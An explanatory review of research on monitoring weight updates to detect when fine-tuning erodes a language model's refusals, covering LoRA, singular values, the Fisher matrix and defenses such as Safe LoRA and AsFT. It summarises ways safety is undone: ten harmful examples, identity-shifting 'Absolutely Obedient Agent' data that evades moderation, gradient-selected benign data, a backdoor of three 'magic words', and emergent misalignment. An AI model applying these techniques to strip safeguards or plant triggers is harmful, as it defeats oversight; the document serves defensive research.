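# Detecting the loss of safety behavior during fine-tuning from the direction of weight updates

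## Weights, gradients and low-rank updates

Large language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, often billions of numbers arranged in a few hundred matrices. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. After release, companies and hobbyists often fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data, such as math problems or customer emails. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce its safety behavior, and can weaken that behavior even when nobody intends harm. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether this loss follows a recognizable direction in the weight changes, and whether a monitor could detect it during training.

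### Refusal and its measurement

The classic result of safety training is that a model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this binary choice between complying and refusing for GPT-5. The training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, while a harmless overview of a sensitive subject can get a high one. Refusal is therefore only a partial measure of such a model's safety, but it is still the usual measure in research on weight changes because refusals are easy to count.

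The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use LlamaGuard3-8B, a model that classifies responses as harmful or not, to identify these answers. A method that takes less compute is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of the response. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares a phrase check with Llama-Guard labels on 91,090 responses, and the two disagree on 9,653 of them, more than one in ten. They can disagree when a damaged model produces gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Small differences in ASR between papers with different judges therefore mean little. Some papers don't use ASR. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025)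 had GPT-4o-mini grade each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that contains harmful answers, while benign fine-tuning uses data without them. Both can undo refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, weakened safety substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 100 harmless examples did serious damage. Screening the training data for toxic content can't detect this problem because the data contains none, which is much of the reason for examining the weights instead.

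### The gradient and the drift

Write θ for all the weights of a model, strung out into one long vector. At each training step the computer takes a small batch of examples and calculates the gradient g, the direction in weight space in which the training loss rises fastest. Plain gradient descent moves a short way against it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. (Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimizer that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight, so the step it takes does not point exactly against the current gradient.)

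A monitor can use either the gradient at one step or the cumulative drift, Δθₜ = θₜ − θ₀, which is the current weights minus the weights at the start of fine-tuning. Under plain gradient descent, the drift is the sum of all the steps, and it can be much less noisy than a single gradient. Suppose every gradient contains the same small push of size 0.1 along some direction, plus independent noise of size 1. In any single gradient, the push makes up about 1% of the squared length. After 10,000 steps, the pushes add up to 1,000, while the noise partly cancels and grows only to about 100, so the push makes up about 99% of the squared length of the drift.

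A weak but persistent pull toward unsafe behavior may be obvious in the drift of the weights even when it is invisible in the gradients. However, by the time the drift is clear, the weights have already moved. An analyst can also compute the gradient for one training example at a time. Wang and colleagues use drift to follow a whole run and one-step updates to score individual examples.

Storing weights at low precision can spoil either measurement. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) first stored the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant bits. Rounding erased most of the small changes, so between 77% and 98% of the weights never moved, and the "update" he measured was an artifact. He reran all the experiments with 32-bit weights.

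### LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Many experiments on safety use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each pretrained matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B is m × r and A is r × n, and training changes only A and B. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gives the number of trainable values per matrix as mn for full fine-tuning and mr + rn for LoRA. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix with r = 8, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million values and LoRA trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The constant α sets how strongly BA is added to W, and it is divided by r so that the user doesn't have to retune when the rank changes. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments that favor α = 2r, which multiplies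 BA by 2.

Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero. The product is then zero, and so is the drift at the first step. From there on the drift of one matrix is

ΔW = W′ − W = (α/r)BA

(Wang and colleagues print this with a minus sign. That must be a slip, since it contradicts their own formula for W′ and would turn every movement toward danger into a movement away from it.)

Every column of BA is a linear combination of the r columns of B, so ΔW has rank at most r however long training runs. It can therefore change its layer's output only within an r-dimensional subspace. This limit follows from the construction and is not evidence about safety. It does reduce the storage needed for monitoring, because A and B hold the whole drift in compact form and make a second copy of the model unnecessary.

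A single LoRA step can have rank up to 2r, as the derivation in *LoRA-Pro* (2024) shows. Changing B by δB and A by δA changes the product BA by roughly B·δA + δB·A, and each term has rank at most r. At the first step, B is zero, so only δB·A remains. The input directions that the adapter responds to at that step come entirely from A's random initialization, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the earliest updates.

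### Singular values, projections and energy

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into separate directions ordered by strength:

ΔW = UΣVᵀ

In the singular value decomposition ΔW = UΣVᵀ, the columns of V and U are perpendicular unit vectors in the layer's input and output spaces, respectively. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. ΔW maps the i-th column of V to the i-th column of U, scaled by σᵢ. The squared size ‖ΔW‖², also called the energy, is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW and equals the sum of the σᵢ². The share of the energy in direction i is σᵢ² divided by this total.

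A LoRA weight update has at most r nonzero singular values, while full fine-tuning has no such limit. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that the updates from full fine-tuning on code had a spectrum much like that of the weights, in which about half of the directions (some 2,000 of 4,096) are needed to cover 90% of the variance. Altaf found similarly high rank when he fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions. Counting singular values above 1% of the largest, the updates reached 97% of full rank, compared with 99.6% for pure noise. But the top direction held 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. A few directions therefore stand out, though a long tail of weak ones holds most of the energy. A concentrated update doesn't imply that the model has learned anything worthwhile. Of all his training sets, text with its words in scrambled order gave the most concentrated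 update, with 9.0% of the energy in the top direction.

To measure how much of an update lies in a chosen subspace, take k perpendicular unit vectors that span it, set them side by side as the columns of U, and form the projection

P = UUᵀ

Uᵀ reads off the coordinates along the k directions, and U rebuilds a matrix from those coordinates alone. The energy ratio is then

‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Ponkshe and colleagues call this the energy-kept ratio. It runs from 0, when the update lies entirely outside the subspace, to 1, when it lies entirely inside. The chance level is k/d, where d is the dimension of the space containing the k directions. This is the average ratio for any update when the subspace is random, because a random subspace favors no direction.

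For example, if the update is the 2 × 2 matrix ΔW = diag(3, 4), with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its energy is 9 + 16 = 25. Projecting onto the first output axis keeps only the 3, so the energy ratio is 9/25, or 36%. The chance level is 50%, because the projection keeps one direction out of two. The update is therefore, if anything, less concentrated on the first axis than expected by chance.

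Whether an update's share is above chance depends on the space used for the comparison. Instead of projecting the columns, one can flatten the matrix into the vector (3, 0, 0, 4) and compare it with the single reference direction (1, 0, 0, 0). The share is again 36%, but a random direction in four dimensions would capture only 25% on average, so the same update is now above chance. Readers therefore need to know k and d to interpret a reported energy ratio.

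For single directions, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, v) = ⟨x, v⟩ / (‖x‖‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the flattened example it is 3/5, whose square is the 36% from before. Unlike the energy ratio, the cosine has a sign, which distinguishes movement toward a reference direction from movement away from it. Wang and colleagues divide by the length of the reference direction but not by the length of the drift, so their projection can rise during training because the drift gets longer, even if the angle stays the same.

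Cosines between long random vectors are tiny. For the 16.8 million numbers of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the typical size is about 1/4096, or 0.0002. A cosine above that level shows little, because real updates are never random, and two harmless runs on similar data may well share directions. The comparison also needs to use drifts rather than raw weights, because the part of the weights that stays the same is much larger than the part that changes. In seven released pairs of a base model and its instruction-trained version, Altaf found cosines of 0.99 or more between the two sets of weights.

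The same arithmetic can compare two subspaces. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let U₁ and U₂ hold the r output directions of a LoRA drift at two moments in training and compute ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²/r. The result is 1 if U₁ and U₂ span the same subspace and 0 if their subspaces are perpendicular. Hu and colleagues had used a similar measure to compare two adapters for GPT-3, with r = 8 and r = 64. The adapters largely shared their top direction (similarity above 0.5) but not the others, which Hu and colleagues suspected were mostly noise. If so, tracking many directions of each drift would do little to improve a monitor.

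### The Fisher matrix

Energy weights all directions equally, but a step of a given length may leave the model's answers unchanged in one direction and ruin them in another. The Fisher matrix F accounts for this difference. It is the average of ggᵀ over many prompts and answers, where g is the gradient of the log-probability that the model assigns to an answer given its prompt. For a small drift Δθ, ΔθᵀFΔθ is approximately the average squared change in these log-probabilities.

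Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, apply this to safety. They draw the prompts from safety-relevant situations and define the loss of safety as the drop in the log-probability of the ideal answers. For small drifts,

loss of safety ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

The formula has no term linear in Δθ because the paper assumes that the starting model is already optimal at the safety task. This is an idealization, and the paper also gives weaker conditions.

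Suppose a model has only two weights and F = diag(100, 1), so that it is a hundred times as sensitive along the first axis as along the second. Let the drift be (0.03, 0.04), a scaled-down version of the earlier example. The loss is ½(100 × 0.0009 + 1 × 0.0016) = 0.0458, and the first axis accounts for 98% of it. But that axis has only 36% of the energy, below the 50% expected by chance, so a monitor that measured only energy would have classified the update as harmless.

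The quadratic form gives the same value for Δθ and −Δθ, so it can't show whether a drift weakens or strengthens refusals. The full matrix is also too big to write down for a large model, since with 8 billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Springer and colleagues therefore work on one weight matrix at a time and first compress its gradients with a random projection.

### Three questions for a monitor

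Springer and colleagues argue that safety behavior is sensitive to only a few directions, and that the ones to monitor are the leading eigenvectors of F, where sensitivity is greatest. If the sensitivity were spread over millions of directions, monitoring a few would not be enough.

Those directions may matter for refusals only because they matter for nearly everything the model does. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the subspaces they tested amplify useful and harmful learning alike. A monitor built on such directions would flag any run that learned a lot, including one that trained the model on math.

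A reference direction fixed before fine-tuning becomes outdated as the model trains. Liu and colleagues measured LoRA subspaces that rotated during training, and Springer and colleagues argue that the safety-sensitive directions rotate too. It is unclear whether a monitor can track both rotations during training, which it would need to do with little enough overhead that people would leave it on.

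## How little fine-tuning it takes to weaken refusals

A monitor may have only a handful of training steps to detect safety loss. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this widely known with their experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models that reliably refused harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and tested each with 330 such requests. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got the worst grade.

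| Fine-tuning data | Amount | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10 examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Harmful answers | 100 examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign) | about 50,000 examples, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | about 15,000 examples, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

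(An epoch is one pass through the data. The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message.)

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama-2 the same way took five gradient steps, with batches of ten. In the previous section's example, the weak push stood out from the drift only after thousands of steps. An attack like this ends long before then, though its push is presumably much stronger.

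The identity-shifting examples contained nothing toxic. They taught the model that it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and had it agree enthusiastically to innocent requests. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers, weakened refusals less and took more steps, about 390 for Alpaca. These datasets are also the closest to what most companies use for fine-tuning, so a useful detector has to detect a rise to 16% as well as one to 80%.

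### Which harmless examples do the damage

Some benign examples weaken refusals far more than others. To find them, *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) computes the gradient g(z) of the loss on the first ten tokens of each example z's answer. One step of gradient descent on z with learning rate η lowers the loss on another example z′ by about η⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩. If z′ has a harmful answer and the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the benign example z also makes that harmful answer slightly more likely.

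He and colleagues averaged the gradients of ten harmful answers to get g_harm, and those of refusals to the same requests to get g_safe. They then ranked the benign examples by

⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked highest by a gradient comparison gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 3.8% for the 100 ranked lowest. The ranking was less reliable on Dolly, where the top 100 gave 53.3% and random examples 8.2%, but the bottom 100 gave 17.5%. Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or math problems. Comparing activations instead of gradients gave a slightly higher ASR for the top 100 on Alpaca (71.0%) and a much lower one on Dolly (31.8%).

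The ranking failed without the second term. On Dolly, fine-tuning on the examples closest to g_harm gave an ASR of 4.9%, while fine-tuning on those furthest from it gave 47.9%. He and colleagues could only guess at the reason. Answers and refusals to the same request probably share features, such as the subject, that subtracting one gradient from the other would remove. The two terms amount to a single inner product with g_harm − g_safe, so one direction, fixed before training, predicted which harmless data would weaken refusals. That is encouraging for a monitor, although each run lasted only 25 steps, so the direction had little time to become outdated.

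However, a method with no reference direction did about as well. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked examples by ‖g(z)‖², the squared length of the gradient, to find outliers. At first, over 90% of the examples they selected had very short answers. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a response, and a one-word answer trains only those tokens. The resulting models answered harmful requests, but too briefly to be of much use.

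Guan and colleagues then added a bonus for longer answers. After training on 100 Dolly examples selected this way, the mean harmfulness grade on Qi and colleagues' test reached 3.71 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for random examples and 3.40 for He and colleagues' method. On Alpaca, the two methods scored about the same, at 3.47 and 3.52. A detector that uses the direction of updates therefore needs to be compared with one that uses only their size.

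In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training process itself caused the loss of safety. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones generated by the model being trained, Llama-3.2-1B. Fine-tuning on these answers reduced safety far less than fine-tuning on the originals, and one epoch on the Dolly version even improved it slightly. This fits the results on gradient size, since a model already assigns high probability to its own answers and training on them tends to produce small gradients.

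Another proposed cause is similarity among the training examples. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) grouped the Alpaca dataset into 20 clusters by the model's activations, without using harmful examples as a guide. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from a cluster of list questions gave a harmfulness score of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for examples chosen by He and colleagues' activation method. The proposed explanation is that the model overfits to uniform data and loses its earlier training.

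The same work also tested the effect of similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers safety-trained the base version of Llama-2-7B themselves. They used 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples that were similar to the later fine-tuning data, dissimilar to it or random, with similarity again judged by activations. Models whose safety data resembled the fine-tuning data ended up more harmful, by as much as 10.33 percentage points.

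In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, left the ASR at 0%, even though ORCA was more similar to a public safety dataset than Alpaca or Dolly were. The similarity was tiny in every case (0.013 for ORCA on a scale from 0 to 1), and they doubt that it explains much. They also measured similarity differently, so their result doesn't strictly contradict the earlier finding. But nobody can yet tell from a dataset's similarity scores whether it is safe to train on.

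### Step size and distance

Kim and colleagues mainly argue that careless training settings cause much of the damage. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 16.0% with their ordinary settings and 4.6% with the best learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps. LoRA gave 3.7%. Tuning the settings helped less on WildJailbreak, a set of requests phrased to get around refusals, where it reduced the ASR from 57.5% to 48.9%.

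Using a moving average of the weights brought the Dolly figure down to 2.7%. It is unclear why, because under the formula as printed, the average trails the current weights by less than one step, which should have almost no effect. The description may be missing a detail.

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to how far the weights move from their starting values. Models that had moved further tended to have a higher attack success rate, and even random noise in the weights destroyed refusals well before it destroyed general ability. If distance alone explained the damage, a monitor would only need to measure how far the weights had moved.

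Judging by the paper's own measurements, the direction of a weight change seems to matter a great deal, not just its size. Refusals disappeared when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, which for a model with 7 billion weights comes to a total length of about 330. The plotted distances for fine-tuned models stay at around 6 or less. If both are ordinary Euclidean lengths, fine-tuning did serious damage with a movement some fifty times shorter. An l2 penalty, which in this kind of work usually keeps the weights near their old values, did little to help. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and made no difference on Alpaca.

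### The effect of language

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. They then tested each model with 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its fine-tuning data.

After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B answered four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Fine-tuning the same model in English barely changed its behavior in English, and fine-tuning in the other languages mostly made it refuse more English requests. Testing only in English would have missed the weakened refusals in Portuguese.

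The other models behaved differently. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whatever language it was trained on. Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant after training in any language except Chinese, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so its overall performance may have been degrading. Scores on a general knowledge test did not consistently predict these changes. The LoRA settings were aggressive, with α/r = 8, but safety also shifted at the more usual value of 2.

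### The rebound account

One explanation for why training on recipes or arithmetic can weaken refusals is that models tend to return toward their pretrained state. Safety data is a tiny fraction of everything a model has been trained on, and on this view, the model's fit to that data degrades first when it is trained on something new.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a related effect from the mathematics of training. Supervised fine-tuning makes the target token more likely by making other tokens less likely, especially those the model currently favors. If the model currently favors refusing, refusals lose the most probability.

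Let π⁺ be the probability that the model gives a safe answer and π⁻ = 1 − π⁺ the probability that it doesn't. Let c⁺ measure how concentrated the next token is when the answer is going to be safe (the sum of the squared token probabilities), and c⁻ the same for unsafe answers. In the simplest version of the theory, the pull on safety from the model's own habits is

rebound = −π⁺c⁺ + π⁻c⁻

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers begin in five equally likely ways, so that c⁻ = 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If every refusal begins with the same token, c⁺ = 1 and the rebound is −0.9 + 0.02 = −0.88. If refusals also begin in five equally likely ways, the rebound is −0.18 + 0.02 = −0.16. The rebound is more than five times as large in magnitude when every refusal begins the same way, so stock refusals are easier to dislodge.

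The training data adds a second term, the driving force, which is positive if the data favors the openings of safe answers over those of unsafe ones. The sum of the two terms is multiplied by π⁺π⁻, which is 0.09 for a model that refuses 90% of the time but only 0.001 for one that refuses 99.9% of the time. A very safe model should therefore hardly change at first and then deteriorate faster. If so, the weights may change noticeably before the ASR does, which is a good reason to monitor them.

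Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on safety training, sentiment and emergent misalignment (explained in the next part). Later fine-tuning reversed the earlier training in all three settings. In the safety experiments, reversal was stronger after training on less varied data, as the formula predicts. Models also relearned lost behaviors faster than they had first learned them.

Fast relearning is evidence that the model has not fully returned to its pretrained state, since relearning would then take as long as the original training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion after finding that the loss on harmful content depends on the weights in much the same way before and after fine-tuning. It interprets this to mean that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential regions of the weights without erasing it. The formula of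 Huang and colleagues is also symmetrical, so a model trained to be harmful should rebound toward safety.

If fine-tuning moved the weights back along the path that safety training took, the reverse of that path would be an obvious reference direction for a monitor. The theory doesn't establish whether this happens, because it describes output probabilities, and many different weight changes can produce the same probabilities.

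### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that results from training on a narrow task. In the best-known case, which Fraser and colleagues summarize, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then misbehaved in response to many requests unrelated to code. Attack success rate (ASR) can miss this problem because it measures compliance with harmful requests, and a misaligned model may give harmful advice in reply to an innocent question.

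*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, compares four ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training. Two keep the model's outputs or activations close to those of a safe model, one steers its activations with a vector for an "evil" persona, and one mixes in ordinary instruction data. Mixing in the examples whose predictability differed most between an aligned model and a misaligned one worked best overall. The criteria also required the model to stay coherent and to learn its task, even a narrowly harmful one. A detector has to make a similar distinction, since a large update toward writing bad code doesn't by itself show that the model will misbehave elsewhere.

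### What safety scores measure

Testing a detector requires knowing which fine-tuning runs damaged safety, but the scores used to measure this can overstate or understate the damage.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 safety questions. After training on ARC, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers, Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Such replies don't help anyone do harm, but the safety classifier, Llama Guard, labeled many of them unsafe. The measured harmfulness of Qwen-3-4B rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and that of Qwen-3-8B from 6.8% to 35.8%. Much of this increase came from the models losing the ability to write rather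 than from a loss of safety.

Fine-tuning often did little damage when the models still wrote normally. For the most accurate version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness rose from 5.1% to 6.9% after training on math problems and fell to 3.6% after training on science questions. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then declined, but Fraser and colleagues, using other models and another judge, had found that it stayed high or kept rising. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026, so it is unclear how much ordinary fine-tuning would weaken those.

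Different safety tests can give opposite results for the same fine-tuned model. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, it was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of harmful prompts from BeaverTails. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and last epochs while the share of requests it complied with rose. This is possible because a model can respond to a dangerous question without giving dangerous information. In He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmful data gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.3% when they searched for refusal phrases, but 65.8% when GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were harmful and useful.

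Refusal rates can also overstate safety, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which presents the software library SafeTune, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a high refusal rate as proof of safety. SafeTune averages the refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests and defines the severity of the damage as the drop in this average from the original model. It separately reports how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, along with results from tests of general ability.

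### When to call a run eroded

A model's safety behavior should count as eroded if the model gives harmful answers more often than it did before fine-tuning, with the same prompts, judge and sampling settings. An absolute threshold would not work. Qwen-3-4B gave harmful answers to 27% of the questions before fine-tuning, so a 20% threshold would label even an unchanged copy as eroded.

Refusal rates also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times, changing only the seed, and after four epochs the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real change, so it is better to leave borderline runs unlabeled or give them a continuous severity score.

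Runs that leave the model producing single letters or gibberish probably need their own category, because labeling them eroded would credit a detector for picking up broken language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity (how hard the text is to predict) of responses to safety questions. For models that now answer only in letters, they suggest rewriting the safety questions as multiple choice.

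Timing also makes alarms hard to judge, since harmfulness can rise and then fall within a run. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in the first epoch, when the model is less safe, but the model recovers by the fifth. If the run were labeled using only the final weights, this correct alarm would be counted as false. Testing saved copies of the model throughout training avoids the mistake but requires many more evaluations.

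Labeling a model's safety behavior "intact" is harder to justify than labeling it "lost", because the label covers only the languages and prompts tested. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 ordinary refusals and 100 harmful examples, each with three "magic words" added to the request. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain test requests, low enough to pass most audits, but 63.3% when the three words were added. An alarm from a weight monitor during that run would have counted as a false positive if judged only by the plain requests.

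## How reference directions for safety are built

A monitor needs a reference direction to compare weight changes with. Researchers have built such directions for safety from released weights, deliberately trained copies of the model, gradients, the Fisher matrix and activations. Most of them wanted to prevent the loss of safety rather than detect it, but a monitor could use the same directions. The methods differ in the compute and access they need. Some directions also lack the sign that a monitor needs to distinguish drift that weakens refusals from drift that strengthens them.

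### Aligned weights minus base weights

The cheapest reference direction is the difference between two released models. Developers of open models often publish both a base model, straight from pretraining, and a chat model with safety training. Subtracting their weights gives, for each matrix,

D = W_aligned − W_base

This requires both sets of weights but no data, training or gradients. However, D also reflects everything else the developer taught the model after pretraining, such as how to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

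Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, used D to repair models after LoRA fine-tuning. For each adapted matrix, they project the update ΔW onto the output directions that D spans, using

C = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ

and compute the cosine between ΔW and CΔW. For a true projection, this cosine is the square root of the energy ratio. If it falls below a threshold τ, they replace ΔW with CΔW, and otherwise they leave ΔW alone. With τ = 0.35 on a dialogue summary task, the method changed 7 matrices of Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 11% of those with adapters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training was weaker, needed about 35%.

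Calculating C took 2.17 seconds on an H100 processor, so they also tried a shortcut that took 0.009 seconds:

C′ = DDᵀ / ‖D‖

The shortcut did slightly better on both safety and answer quality. The main results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Fine-tuning data | Method | ASR | Harmfulness (1–5) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 3.0% | 1.06 | 6.31 |
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 95.8% | 4.66 | 4.54 |
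| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 3.0% | 1.06 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 45.5% | 2.63 | 50.7% |
| 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 1.30 | 49.8% |
| Alpaca (benign) | LoRA | 86.7% | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| Alpaca (benign) | Safe LoRA | 6.7% | 1.09 | 5.62 |

(The task score is answer quality out of 10, except for the dialogues, where it is word overlap with reference summaries. The ASR comes from a search for refusal phrases, which probably explains why it is so high for Alpaca when the harmfulness grade is moderate.)

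The benefit was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training on the mixed dialogue data, Safe LoRA reduced the ASR from 20.6% to 10.3%, while adding safety examples to the training data reduced it to 8.5%.

It is unclear how much of this success depends on the direction of D. The attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, so D is square too. If DᵀD has an inverse, then so does D, which makes C the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. If DᵀD has no inverse, the formula for C is undefined. Any benefit from the exact version must therefore come from rounding errors or from a substitute for the inverse.

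The shortcut multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of D by σᵢ²/‖D‖, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value of D, so it is not a projection. If D is small and spreads its energy over many directions, all these factors are close to zero and the method removes most of the update. This would explain the results on purely harmful data, where Hsu and colleagues processed every adapted matrix and the model returned almost exactly to its original scores.

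Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, delete the adapters they consider unsafe. They argue that cosines discriminate poorly in high dimensions, so they select adapters by comparing the distance ‖ΔW − CΔW‖ with its average over all layers. They also tested this rule with Safe LoRA's replacement step instead of deletion, and on the mixed dialogue data this combination gave the lowest harmfulness of all the fine-tuning methods they compared. But the distance grows with the length of the update, so the rule tends to select the matrices that moved furthest, whatever their direction.

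### A penalty for leaving the alignment direction

Safe LoRA intervenes after training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use D during training, by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

Here, I is the identity matrix and C has the same formula as in Safe LoRA. The penalty raises the loss only for movement away from D, and the constant λ sets its strength. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 worked about equally well, but task accuracy dropped above 10.

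Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, using 1,000 examples each time, 10% of them harmful. They measured the harmful score, which is the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier labels unsafe. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average harmful score of 35.5% and task accuracy of 63.1%, compared with 14.5% and 62.2% for Safe LoRA and 6.9% and 65.6% for AsFT. On news classification with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AsFT reduced the harmful score from 73.6% to 15.2%. The evidence on benign fine-tuning is weaker because there was little damage to prevent. When the news data contained no harmful examples, Llama-2's harmful score was only 2.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT.

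The method relies on the claim that the region in which a model stays safe, which Yang and colleagues call a "narrow safety basin", extends much further along D than along the drift from harmful fine-tuning. They moved the weights of three models in straight lines and recorded how far they could go before refusals failed. The distance along D was 13 times the distance along the drift for Llama-2, 44 times for Qwen-2 and 67 times for Gemma-2.

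They also found an average cosine of 0.0006 between D and the drifts from harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.0085 between D and random directions, and concluded that harmful drift is unusually close to perpendicular to D. But the random baseline looks far too high. It should be about 0.0002 even for a single 4096 × 4096 matrix, which would make the harmful drifts slightly more aligned with D than expected by chance. Almost every direction is also nearly perpendicular to D, including those needed for useful tasks, so being nearly perpendicular doesn't indicate harm.

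The effect of the penalty depends on how one reads the formula for C. If D is an invertible square matrix, C is the identity and the penalty is always zero. If D is one long vector, I − C removes a single direction out of millions, and the penalty is almost the same as one on the total length of the drift. When Yang and colleagues penalized movement along D instead, the harmful score stayed high, but this isn't surprising on the single-vector reading, because the weights could still move in every other direction. Comparing AsFT with a penalty on total drift would be more informative. Kim and colleagues found that an l2 penalty did little for refusals, which suggests that limiting length is not the whole explanation, though their data and settings were different.

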